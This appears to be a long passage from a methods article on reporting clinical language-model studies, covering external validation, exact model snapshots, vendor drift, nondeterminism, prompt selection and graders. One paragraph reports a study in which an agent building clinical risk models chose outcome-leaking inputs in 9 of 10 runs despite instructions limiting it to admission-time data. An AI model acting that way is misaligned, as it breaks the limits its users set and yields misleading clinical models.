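| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The US-tuned models scored 15 to 26 points lower in Pakistan. Tuning on just 120 local notes recovered most of the loss. The locally tuned models then did badly on the US notes, so local tuning improved them for one hospital without making them more robust. Different teams labelled the two collections, and some of the loss may reflect different habits about where a phrase begins and ends. The drop was even larger on a second task, answering questions about a note. ClinicalBERT's ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference wording an answer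 shares in the same order, fell from 0.93 to 0.29, then rose to 0.79 after local tuning.

GPT-3.5, which had no fine-tuning, was the exception, scoring 0.77 on the US notes and 0.91 on the Pakistani ones. Hasheminasab and colleagues speculate that its broader training helped. Its scores are probably not comparable with those of the other four models. GPT-3.5's recall (sensitivity) equals its accuracy in every test, which happens when a team averages recall across classes, weighted by class size, and the other models' figures don't show this pattern. The result still suggests that an off-the-shelf model need not lose accuracy when used in another country, but GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

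Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model trained on clinical oncology data predicts cancer progression*, fine-tuned larger models, versions of Llama with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters, to judge from radiology reports whether a patient's cancer was getting worse. They trained the models on reports from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, then tested them on 600 reports, each from a different patient, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

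| Model | AUROC, New York | AUROC, UCSF | Accuracy, New York | Accuracy, UCSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.89 | 86% | 80% |
| 33 billion parameters | 0.97 | 0.88 | 90% | 78% |

Zhu and colleagues call this a slight drop, but the larger model's errors more than doubled, from 10 to 22 in every 100 reports. Its lead over the smaller model also disappeared, so a hospital that chose it based on the New York scores would have got a slower model that was no better in AUROC or accuracy. The two samples do not match exactly, because New York's included pancreatic cancer, on which the models did especially well, while UCSF's covered only breast, lung and prostate cancer. For lung cancer alone, the AUROC at UCSF was 0.95.

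Models commonly perform worse on external data than on internal data. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, also found this pattern.

The size of a drop also depends on the measure. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) describes a model that writes reports from recordings of brain activity. The team compared a model trained at the test site with one trained elsewhere, using the same test patients, which is a cleaner comparison than one model's scores at two sites. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, was 0.56 for the local model and 0.36 for the outside one. BERTScore, which compares meaning, was 0.87 and 0.80. The team concludes that the outside model kept much of the content but lost the local reporting style. That is plausible, but BERTScore tends to be high even for texts with little in common, and neither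 score shows whether the findings are correct.

In *The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes*, Menezes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test of a fixed prompt, asking GPT-4 the same 14 questions about 56 notes from eight hospitals in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Italy. The team had too few notes for a pilot, so they developed the prompt without using notes from any hospital. Two physicians at each hospital judged the answers for that hospital's seven notes. Both physicians agreed with GPT-4 on 79% of answers overall (88% for Spanish notes, 84% for Italian and 77% for English).

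The judging may have affected GPT-4's results as much as the language did, so we can't conclude from them that GPT-4 reads Spanish better than English. The results for each language other than English come from seven notes from one hospital, and each hospital had its own judges, who saw GPT-4's answers before writing their own. In Singapore, the two physicians compared their responses before submitting them, because of a misunderstanding. Subtracting the results that exclude Singapore from the full results shows that both agreed with GPT-4 on 88 of 98 answers there (90%), compared with 366 of 490 (75%) at the other five English-language hospitals.

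### How rare external validation is

*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies from a search that ended in June 2024, and only 2 of them (7%) did external validation. With so few studies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 21%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a reporting checklist for medical summarisation, cites the 7% figure.

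The two papers also define external validation differently. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* describes it as a test on data from institutions or populations that had no part in development. Bednarczyk and colleagues counted any dataset not used in training, which could include a second dataset from the same hospital. The share of studies that tested on data from another hospital may therefore be below 7%. Both studies counted in that figure used only automated scores for the external test, so no clinician judged those summaries.

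At the other extreme, Sulaimanov and colleagues found external validation in 69 of 91 brain and spine imaging studies (76%). Given their search terms, that figure is probably too high for the field as a whole. Far fewer of these studies reported calibration (28), and only 21 checked it on external patients.

Neither figure applies to clinical language-model studies in general, most of which use no real patient data, let alone data from a second hospital.

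### One external test or a local test everywhere

Some researchers think external validation gets too much credit. Wong and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Van Calster and others called *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model*. A test at one hospital shows how the model performed at that hospital in that year. Studies of Epic's first model reported AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so a hospital that had read only one of them could have concluded that the model was no better than chance or that it worked well. On this view, a hospital should test the model on its own patients before using it, and again as its patients and records change.

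This argument holds for the decision to start using a model in care. Wong and colleagues recommend local validation for the same reason, and a hospital can do it by running the model on enough of its patients without showing anyone the output.

The option of testing a model locally is a weak reason to skip the external test. Any of the hundreds of hospitals that installed Epic's first model could have checked it, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without checking them. Many hospitals are also too small to run a useful test quickly. One with 5,000 admissions a year, 2% of them with the outcome, would need two years to collect 200 cases. And a model that fails at three varied hospitals is probably not worth testing at a fourth. A small hospital that has to rely on results from elsewhere should look for the site most like its own, which it can do only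 if the paper reports the sites separately and describes their patients.

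## Stating exactly which model was tested

When the invented hospital team writes that it fine-tuned "GPT-4o", readers can't tell which model it used, because OpenAI has released snapshots under this name dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, warn that a service advertising "gpt-4o" may run any of the three without notice.

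### One name, several systems

"ChatGPT" is vaguer still, because it names a product built around a model. OpenAI adds system instructions, which the model receives before the user's question and which the user normally can't see. ChatGPT may also use details from earlier chats in a new one.

The product may even choose between models. For *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, the researchers picked GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT's menu for every query in that part of the study, but OpenAI's software decided whether the "Instant" or the "Thinking" variant answered, and the researchers could not see which one did. In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing a system that can switch models mid-chat when a message touches on a sensitive or emotional topic. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that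 ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. This only partly helps researchers, because the system switches models message by message and the question is a new message, which a different model may answer.

A vendor can change the system instructions without changing the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. The company blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

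The model behind an API name can also change, because some names are aliases for whatever model the vendor currently assigns to them. According to *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), the alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to DeepSeek-V4-Flash in July 2026. But *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists "deepseek-chat" as V3 for runs between 19 and 28 August. Unless DeepSeek moved the alias back to an older model, one of the two papers is wrong, and the alias alone isn't enough to determine which.

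### Behaviour that changes under an unchanged name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to this problem in 2023. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing chatbots' brand recommendations, summarises their finding as substantial drift in ChatGPT's accuracy and style, some of it under an unchanged version name. The models they tested are now only of historical interest, but vendors still update models without renaming them.

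On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In a test on 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 77% of responses met OpenAI's standard before the update and 91% did after it. For another group of sensitive conversations, the share rose from 27% to 92%. These figures, from heise's *ChatGPT*, a German news report, label both versions GPT-5. OpenAI ran the tests itself and used hard cases, so the results don't describe ordinary chats. Still, a study that asked ChatGPT about suicide from late September to mid-October would have mixed two quite different systems. OpenAI published its detailed account, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), on 27 October, more than three weeks after the update.

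Outsiders can sometimes detect an unannounced change to a model. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to an API, requested one token, and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because the vendor processes many requests at once on different machines. The team therefore compared averages from two periods and tested whether the difference was larger than expected by chance.

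Researchers checked 189 API endpoints (a model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected undisclosed changes on 29 of them (15%). Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, so even naming an open-weight model does not identify exactly which system was tested if another company hosted it. Only three affected commercial models, but this is weak evidence that they are more stable, because the method works only on APIs that return log-probabilities, and many don't. The method also cannot distinguish new parameters from new hardware, or show whether the answers got better or worse.

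A clinical team could use the same check during its own study. Running it hourly at GPT-4.1's prices costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for rerunning 100 multiple-choice questions every hour. The multiple-choice questions were no better at detecting deliberate changes to small models.

### Twelve thyroid cases, eleven months apart

*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the medical advice of three chatbots changed over time. The researchers wrote 12 cases about thyroid nodules and small thyroid cancers, each with three or four possible answers, such as watching a 7 mm cancer or removing the whole thyroid. They gave the cases to the chatbots on 23 April 2024 and again on 23 March 2025, using the same prompt and user account.

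| Chatbot | Answers that changed | Matched guidelines in 2024 | Matched guidelines in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 of 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini | 7 of 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Copilot | 5 of 12 | 8 | 10 |

Sixteen of 36 answers changed (44%), and each chatbot ended up a little closer to the guidelines. The counts by direction are inconsistent for ChatGPT and Copilot. Effraimidis and colleagues report that three of each chatbot's answers moved towards the guidelines and two moved away, but that would be a net gain of one, not two, and only four of ChatGPT's answers changed in total. Gemini's figures are consistent. Two of its seven changed answers were outside the guidelines both times, so three of the other five must have moved towards the guidelines and two away.

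The study also doesn't show that updates caused the changes, because it reports no repeat runs on the same day. If a chatbot gives a different answer to 30% of such cases when asked twice, about four of 12 answers will change without any update. Asking each question several times on both dates would have separated the effect of updates from random variation. The model names also do little to identify the cause. Effraimidis and colleagues write that chatbot versions changed between the two dates, but their methods section lists only GPT-3.5 for ChatGPT and only GPT-4 Turbo for Copilot.

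### Chat window, API or local copy

How much a team can say about its model depends on how it reached it.

| | Chat window | API | Local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team controls | The question, the account and a few switches, such as memory | The snapshot if the vendor offers one, its own system instructions, most settings | The model files, all instructions and settings, the software and hardware |
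| The team can record | The name on the screen, the account type, the time, the full answer | The model name requested and returned, the time, the settings sent, an ID for each response | The exact files, their numerical precision, software versions, hardware |
| Still unknown | The snapshot, hidden instructions, any switching between models | Whether the vendor changed anything behind the name | Often the training text |

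APIs don't always offer a dated model name. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* lists o3-2025-04-16 and claude-sonnet-4-20250514, but also plain gemini-2.5-pro. When the name has no date, it is even more important to report when the model was run.

Whatever the route, a paper should state:

- the developer and the full model name, including the snapshot if there is one
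- whether the team used a chat window, an API or a local copy, and why
- the dates of every run, separately for each model
- the training cutoff, if the developer has published it, because readers need it to judge contamination
- the team's own system instructions in full, and any known instructions, memory or search tools that the vendor added
- for a local copy, where the model files came from, their commit hash, and any modification, including fine-tuning

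Each model needs its own test dates. One reporting example that Park and colleagues reprint gives a single range, 29 April to 15 May 2024, for four models including GPT-4o. The first GPT-4o snapshot is dated 13 May, so that model's runs probably took place in the last three days of the range.

### Logging every request

*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) documents an API study unusually well. The team asked a model to choose antibiotics for 493 past admissions to a hospital in Bucharest and compared its choices with the doctors'. The paper gives the model name that the API returned (gpt-5.2), the version of the software that sent the requests, and the times of the run (13:23:14 to 13:39:43 UTC on 7 February 2026). The team also logged the time and response ID of each request and protected the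 records with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents so that later changes can be detected.

The model name "gpt-5.2" is a weak point because it has no date. The precise times partly make up for this, since a run of under 17 minutes leaves little room for an update halfway through, and OpenAI's records might show which version was running then. Outsiders can't read the full exchanges because the team withheld the patient-level prompts and answers for privacy.

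Bao and colleagues log both the model name they requested and the name the API returned, so that a mismatch shows up, but they warn that this still does not establish a fixed version. They study whether AI agents that build clinical risk models choose inputs that leak the outcome. In August 2026, the agent running on deepseek-chat chose such inputs in 9 of 10 runs, although its instructions limited it to information available at admission. In September, agents running on newer models from DeepSeek and OpenAI did so in none of 10 runs each. Bao and colleagues had not kept full logs in August, so nobody can now check what happened in those nine runs.

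### A commit hash for each local model

A team that runs a local copy of a model can identify its files exactly. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) selected 16 open-weight models to answer questions about 183 patients' records, most of them in Finnish. Fourteen of the models fitted into the memory of the hospital's offline computer. For all 16, the supplement gives the online repository and a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact version of the repository's files. For example, the hash for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct begins 1605565b. The team also states in the supplement that it did not modify any of the models before testing them.

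But two teams can download the same files and still run different systems. To save memory, many hospitals store each parameter with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Saukkoriipi and colleagues tested three levels of precision on the same 1,664 questions:

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.3% | 65.1% | 92.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.8% | 11.2% | 81.3% |
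| Qwen3-30B | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% |

Every figure in a row has the same commit hash, so a paper must also state the precision. Eight bits preserve more detail than four, so the collapse at 8-bit is unlikely to come from lost precision alone. Saukkoriipi and colleagues attribute it to the design of the models and the method of quantization. A fault in how the software handled these models could also explain it, so a paper should give the software versions too.

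### When the chat product is the right thing to test

A study of what patients are likely to read should test the chat product rather than the API, because parents worried about a child's bruises will open a free chatbot. An API test leaves out the product's hidden instructions, memory and switching between models, any of which might make the advice safer or more dangerous. A study that tests the product should limit its claims to that product on those dates, not the underlying model.

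In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, Dinç, Akay and Ates (2026) show how much such a study can document. They put 40 parents' questions about a childhood bleeding disorder to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all on 16 May 2026. They used the default settings, cleared the context before each question and kept the first answer. They recorded anything the vendor withheld, such as the system instructions, as not disclosed.

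Dinç and colleagues also published every prompt, every raw answer and every reviewer's score. Nobody can rerun the May version of a free chatbot, but readers can still check the two Gemini answers that were counted as unsafe, one of which gave unsupported advice about the MMR vaccine. Two unsafe answers in 40 is a rate of 5% (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 16.9%), and Dinç and colleagues acknowledge that one answer per question can't establish how often such errors occur.

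Other chat studies suggest further precautions:

1. Open a new account and record its type, the country and the browser. For a study of patients' experience, leave memory and search at their defaults, since a new account has no earlier chats to draw on. *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models* switched these features off, which made sense because it was testing the models' own knowledge.

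2. Save a screenshot of the model menu and the time of each answer. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* gives the browser version down to the last digit, but its team kept no screenshots, no times for single answers and no record of the account type.

3. Report the name on the screen as a label, not as a verified snapshot. If the screen shows no name, don't guess one. For *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, the team tested OpenEvidence, a chatbot that searches the medical literature. It displayed no model name, so the paper names only the platform.

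4. Finish within a day or two, and repeat some of the first questions at the end.

5. If the budget allows, send the same questions to a dated API snapshot as well. The results won't describe the chat product, but other teams will have something they can try to repeat while the snapshot remains available.

### A model methods paragraph

The invented hospital team's first version reads: "We fine-tuned GPT-4o (OpenAI) to predict death in hospital. We carried out the study in early 2025."

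A complete version could read: "We fine-tuned gpt-4o-2024-08-06 (OpenAI, proprietary, training cutoff October 2023) through OpenAI's API on 3 March 2025. We used the API because it let us fix the snapshot and send each note separately. On 10 March 2025, between 09:02 and 14:47 UTC, we sent the 10,019 test notes to the fine-tuned model, each as an independent request. Every response listed the model name we had requested. Supplement 1 gives that name and our system instructions in full. OpenAI does not disclose whether it adds instructions of its own. We used no memory, web search or document store. Supplement 2 lists the time, the requested and returned names and the response ID for every request. At the end of the run we sent the first 100 notes again, and 99 of the 100 predictions were unchanged."

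If the team had used a local model without fine-tuning, the model description could read: "We downloaded Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (open-weight, training cutoff December 2023) from Meta's official Hugging Face repository and ran it at 16-bit precision on two 80 GB NVIDIA A100 processors. We did not modify the model. Supplement 1 gives the full commit hash, our system instructions, the software versions and the dates of all runs."

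## Reporting prompts, settings and repeated runs

Naming the exact model snapshot does not guarantee that a repeated run will give the same answer. In *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records*, Wals Zurita, Miras del Rio and colleagues (2025) used a dated release of GPT-4 to list each patient's other illnesses from the same 250 Spanish patient histories on ten consecutive days. One history mentioned mild emphysema and many years of smoking, but not chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which often goes with them. GPT-4 listed COPD for this patient in five of the ten runs.

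### Why the same question gets different answers

The main cause is sampling. Suppose a model has written "The most likely diagnosis is" and gives "pneumonia" a probability of 60%, "COVID-19" 30% and "pneumothorax" 10%. At a temperature of 1, the program draws the next word in those proportions. At another temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

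| Temperature | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of zero, a model on a vendor's servers often gives different text on repeated runs, even though the program always takes the most probable token. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0 on a computer, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so the answer can depend on how busy the server is.

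Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one request to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The texts were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the birthplace of the physicist Richard Feynman as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 texts were identical. This increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds in a test with a smaller model.

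Rounding matters most when the next token is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant effects for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible ones near 0 or 1. Long answers are also more susceptible to rounding than a plain yes or no, because one changed token can alter everything after it.

A seed is the starting number for the program's random draws. The same seed and probabilities produce the same draws, but a seed can't correct for rounding or a change of model. Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026), in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, cite experiments in which commercial models still gave different responses with a seed, even when the vendor returned the same "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify its configuration. Models on local hardware came much closer to exact repetition.

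Some services don't offer these settings. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting on Amazon's cloud service, and *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, notes that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero. A paper should report these restrictions, or readers may assume that the temperature was left out by mistake.

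Setting the temperature to zero can also hide uncertainty in a model's output. GPT-4 might have recorded COPD for the emphysema patient every time, or never, and nobody would have learned that it could give either answer. A result at temperature zero also does not describe what a doctor gets from a chatbot at its default setting.

Earlier exchanges in the same chat can also change an answer, so the paper needs to report whether the researchers asked each question in its own chat or API request.

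### How much answers vary

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each analyzed every history ten times. GPT-4's results for every illness were the same all ten times for 73.6% of the histories, compared with 59.2% for GPT-3.5. (The abstract gives 76% for GPT-4.) Both models are now old, as are those in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review by Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026) on cancer treatment meetings. In one study cited in the review, only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent. In another, all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were, but the studies covered different cancers, so the gap may not be due to the models alone.

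Newer models' answers still vary between runs. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on two clinical benchmarks. The standard deviation of its overall score was at most 0.4 points, but the model gave the same set of answers in all five runs for only 29.7% to 74.9% of the questions, depending on the benchmark and on how it received the patient's information. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, so a stable average doesn't mean that a doctor would get consistent answers about one patient.

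Overall scores can also change between identical runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether models support clinical claims with exact quotes. On one of its main measures, GPT-5.4 scored 75.6%, 81.3% and 78.5% in three identical rounds, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7%. The main text uses only the first round, in which five of the six models had their lowest scores. That would be unusual by chance alone, so something the models had in common, perhaps in the scoring, may have changed after the first round.

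Consistency also depends on the question format. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, a 2026 study of the blood disorder thalassemia, ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and three other models were consistent across sessions on about 93% to 95% of single-choice questions, but on 72% to 84% of questions that could have several right answers. More reasoning does not always improve consistency. In *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, ChatGPT-5's repeated answers were less consistent in Thinking mode (weighted kappa 0.54) than in normal mode (0.70). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

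Studies with different numbers of runs are hard to compare because the chance that all runs agree falls as runs are added. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but the chance of at least one disagreement is 27% with three runs, 41% with five and 65% with ten. GPT-4's 73.6% agreement would have been higher if Wals Zurita and colleagues had stopped after three days. A paper should also report the share of pairs of runs that agree, which does not tend to fall as runs are added. In one *ClinSeekAgent* test, all five runs scored the same on 80.9% of questions, while two runs did so on 90.4% on average.

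Teams testing a system that takes actions should compare its actions between runs, as well as its scores. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small open-weight models 50 tasks, such as ordering a test, in a simulated record system and ran each task five times. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28, a code, dose or other clinical detail changed. But the benchmark marked all five runs as failures in 22 of the 43 tasks, so the scores for those tasks did not vary. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that these rates may not apply to other models.

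### Four scores for consistency

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) propose standard measures in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, using definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is agreement under identical conditions, while reproducibility is agreement under different conditions chosen in advance, which in their study are five prompts. This definition of reproducibility is narrower than the usual one, in which another team obtains the same result.

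For each, they compare the meanings of the answers and measure the uncertainty in the probabilities behind them. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. They measure uncertainty as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, over the 30 most likely tokens. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest, at log₂ 30 or about 4.9, when all 30 are equally likely.

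| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Semantic repeatability | Average cosine similarity between pairs of runs, plus 1, divided by 2 |
| Internal repeatability | 1 − (average entropy / log₂ 30) |
| Semantic reproducibility | As for semantic repeatability, but between the average embeddings for each prompt |
| Internal reproducibility | 1 − (average difference in entropy between prompts / log₂ 30) |

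All four measures range from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more consistency. If a model always gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, its entropy would be 1 and its internal repeatability about 0.80.

Internal repeatability measures the model's uncertainty from token to token rather than the differences between runs, so a team could estimate it from a single run. Internal reproducibility can be perfect even when two prompts lead to opposite diagnoses, as long as the model is equally uncertain under both. The semantic scores may also barely differ when the diagnosis changes, because two answers that differ only in the name of the disease may have similar embeddings. A clinical study should also count how often the diagnosis changes.

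Shyr and colleagues tested the framework on 518 licensing-exam questions and 90 unpublished rare-disease cases. They ran GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and the very small Llama 3.2-1B 100 times on each question or case with each prompt, at a temperature of 0.5, producing 912,000 answers. Scores varied less from prompt to prompt on the rare-disease cases than on the exam questions. The abstract makes a different claim, that the responses were less variable. Shyr and colleagues suggest that complex cases make a model's answers vary less, but the rare-disease cases were also longer and more detailed.

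GPT-4's repeatability on the exam questions did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect diagnoses under four of the five prompts. Under the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, internal repeatability was higher for correct diagnoses. However, correctness was judged from GPT-4's answers in an earlier study, not from these 100 runs, which could have hidden a link between repeatability and accuracy.

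### Small changes in wording

Park and colleagues cite a radiology study in which a model gave substantially different outputs when asked to "calculate" rather than "determine" a LI-RADS category, a grade for how likely a liver lesion is to be cancer. A paper that only describes its prompt ("we asked the model to grade each lesion") therefore omits wording that can change the result.

*Can ChatGPT pass the polish national medical specialization examination*, a 2026 study of orthopaedics exams, tested prompts that told ChatGPT to answer as a professor, a resident or another kind of respondent. Scores ranged from 68% to 86% across prompts and exam sessions. Agreement was highest between the professor and resident prompts, but their kappa was only 0.63. As in the thyroid study, some of the disagreement between prompts may be ordinary variation between runs.

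*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares the effects of repeating a prompt and changing it slightly, though not on medical questions. At temperature zero, about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs were distinct when the prompt stayed the same, and 57% were distinct when the researchers altered it slightly. At temperature 0.7, nearly every output was distinct in both cases.

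Differences in wording between repeated answers are often harmless. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026), only 11% to 26% of repeated answers matched word for word, but their similarity in meaning was 0.94 to 0.97. If the answers contain a diagnosis, dose or category, a team should compare that, and compare the wording only if the text itself is the product.

### Choosing the prompt on the test cases

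Most teams try several prompts and keep the best. If they choose it by its score on the test cases, that score is too high, even when all the prompts are equally good.

Suppose a team tests ten prompts on the same 200 cases, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, so the team would report about 84% instead of 80%. The inflation is about 8 points with 50 cases and about 2 with 1,000.

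Real prompts tend to fail on the same hard cases, which makes the inflation smaller. With a correlation of 0.75 between the scores, the inflation would halve to about 2 points on 200 cases. To calculate the correction, a reader needs to know how many prompts the team tried and how much the prompts' errors overlapped.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on separate cases and run only the final version on the test cases. Wals Zurita and colleagues reserved 50 histories for this and revised the prompt until GPT-4 did at least as well as a physician. They used only GPT-4 when revising the prompt, which may have given it an advantage over GPT-3.5 in the final comparison. Park and colleagues give the example of another study, in which radiologists wrote 160 fictitious liver MRI reports. The team used 20 to develop prompts and 140 for testing, and added 72 real reports as an external test.

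A prompt writer who has read the test cases may leak information by tailoring the prompt to those cases, even without reusing any of them. Park and colleagues therefore recommend stating whether the prompt writers were blinded to the test data. They also prefer the term "prompt development data" to "training data", because prompt development does not change the model's parameters.

### Rules for combining runs

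If a team runs each question three times, it has to decide what counts as a right answer. Suppose each run is right 80% of the time, independently of the others:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the runs | 0.8 | 80% |
| Majority right | 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 | 89.6% |
| At least one right | 1 − 0.2³ | 99.2% |
| All three right | 0.8³ | 51.2% |

The same answers can thus score 51% under a strict rule or 99% under a lenient one, and published studies use both kinds. Koç, Ataş and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination*, required all three runs to agree. One radiology study that Park and colleagues quote asked the model for three possible diagnoses five times, and counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere among these guesses, of which there could be up to fifteen.

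Runs of one model are rarely independent. A model that always gets the same 80% of questions right scores 80% under every rule. Güler, Grieb and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Plastic Surgery Education*, show how much the rule matters in practice. They gave 14 models 100 exam questions five times each:

| Model | Average of five runs | Right in at least three runs |
|---|---|---|
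| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.2% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 87.0% | 90% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 61.6% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.2% | 39% |

Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 Pro disappears under majority voting. Voting helps on questions a model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong, which is why DeepSeek's score fell. Mistral's single runs ranged from 39% to 79%, so a study with one run could have reported either figure. Falcon H1 gave the same answers in every run but got 31% of the questions wrong.

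The rule for scoring repeated runs should match the intended use. If a doctor will ask the model once, the average across runs is the appropriate figure. A majority vote is right for software that will ask five times and use the most common answer. Counting a question as correct when at least one run is right makes sense only if somebody can reliably pick out the right answer.

Asking a model the same questions again does not enlarge the sample of questions. Güler and colleagues calculated Claude's 95% confidence interval, 87.3% to 92.5%, as if it had answered 500 separate questions rather than 100. With 100 questions, a score of 90% has an interval of about 83% to 94%. *Performance of large language models*, a 2026 study of a urology exam, has a similar problem. Grok 4.1 averaged 70.4% on 240 questions, with an interval of 69.6% to 71.2%, and the study concludes that chance is unlikely to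 explain its failure to reach the 74% pass mark. But that interval covers only variation between runs. Allowing for the choice of questions widens it to about 64% to 76%, so Grok might pass another exam of the same difficulty.

### When another model marks the answers

Free-text answers take clinicians a long time to mark, so many teams use a second model as a grader. The grader's mistakes then affect the reported accuracy. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will score 79%, and one with 50% will score 55%. If the team switches to a grader that still accepts 95% of right answers but accepts 30% of wrong ones, the same two models will score 82% and 62.5%, and the gap between them will shrink from 24 percentage points to 19.5.

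Language models used as graders also vary from run to run. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* had an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters grade each answer once, at a temperature of 0.2. The tested models differed most on the grader's score, and the team acknowledges that grading each answer only once leaves the grader's randomness in the results.

If a language model grades the answers, the paper should report its snapshot, full instructions, settings and number of runs, just as it does for the model under test. It should also say whether the grader was given the correct answers. Two clinicians who don't know which model wrote each answer should mark a random sample, and the paper should report how often the grader accepted answers they rejected and how often it rejected answers they accepted.

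### What to write

A paper should give:

- every prompt in full, ready to copy and run
- how many prompts the team tried, on which cases, and whether the writers had seen the test cases
- the temperature, seed and reasoning mode, or a statement that the service did not offer them
- whether each case had its own request or chat
- the number of runs, the rule for combining them and the reason for it
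- the share of pairs of runs that agreed
- the details of any grader

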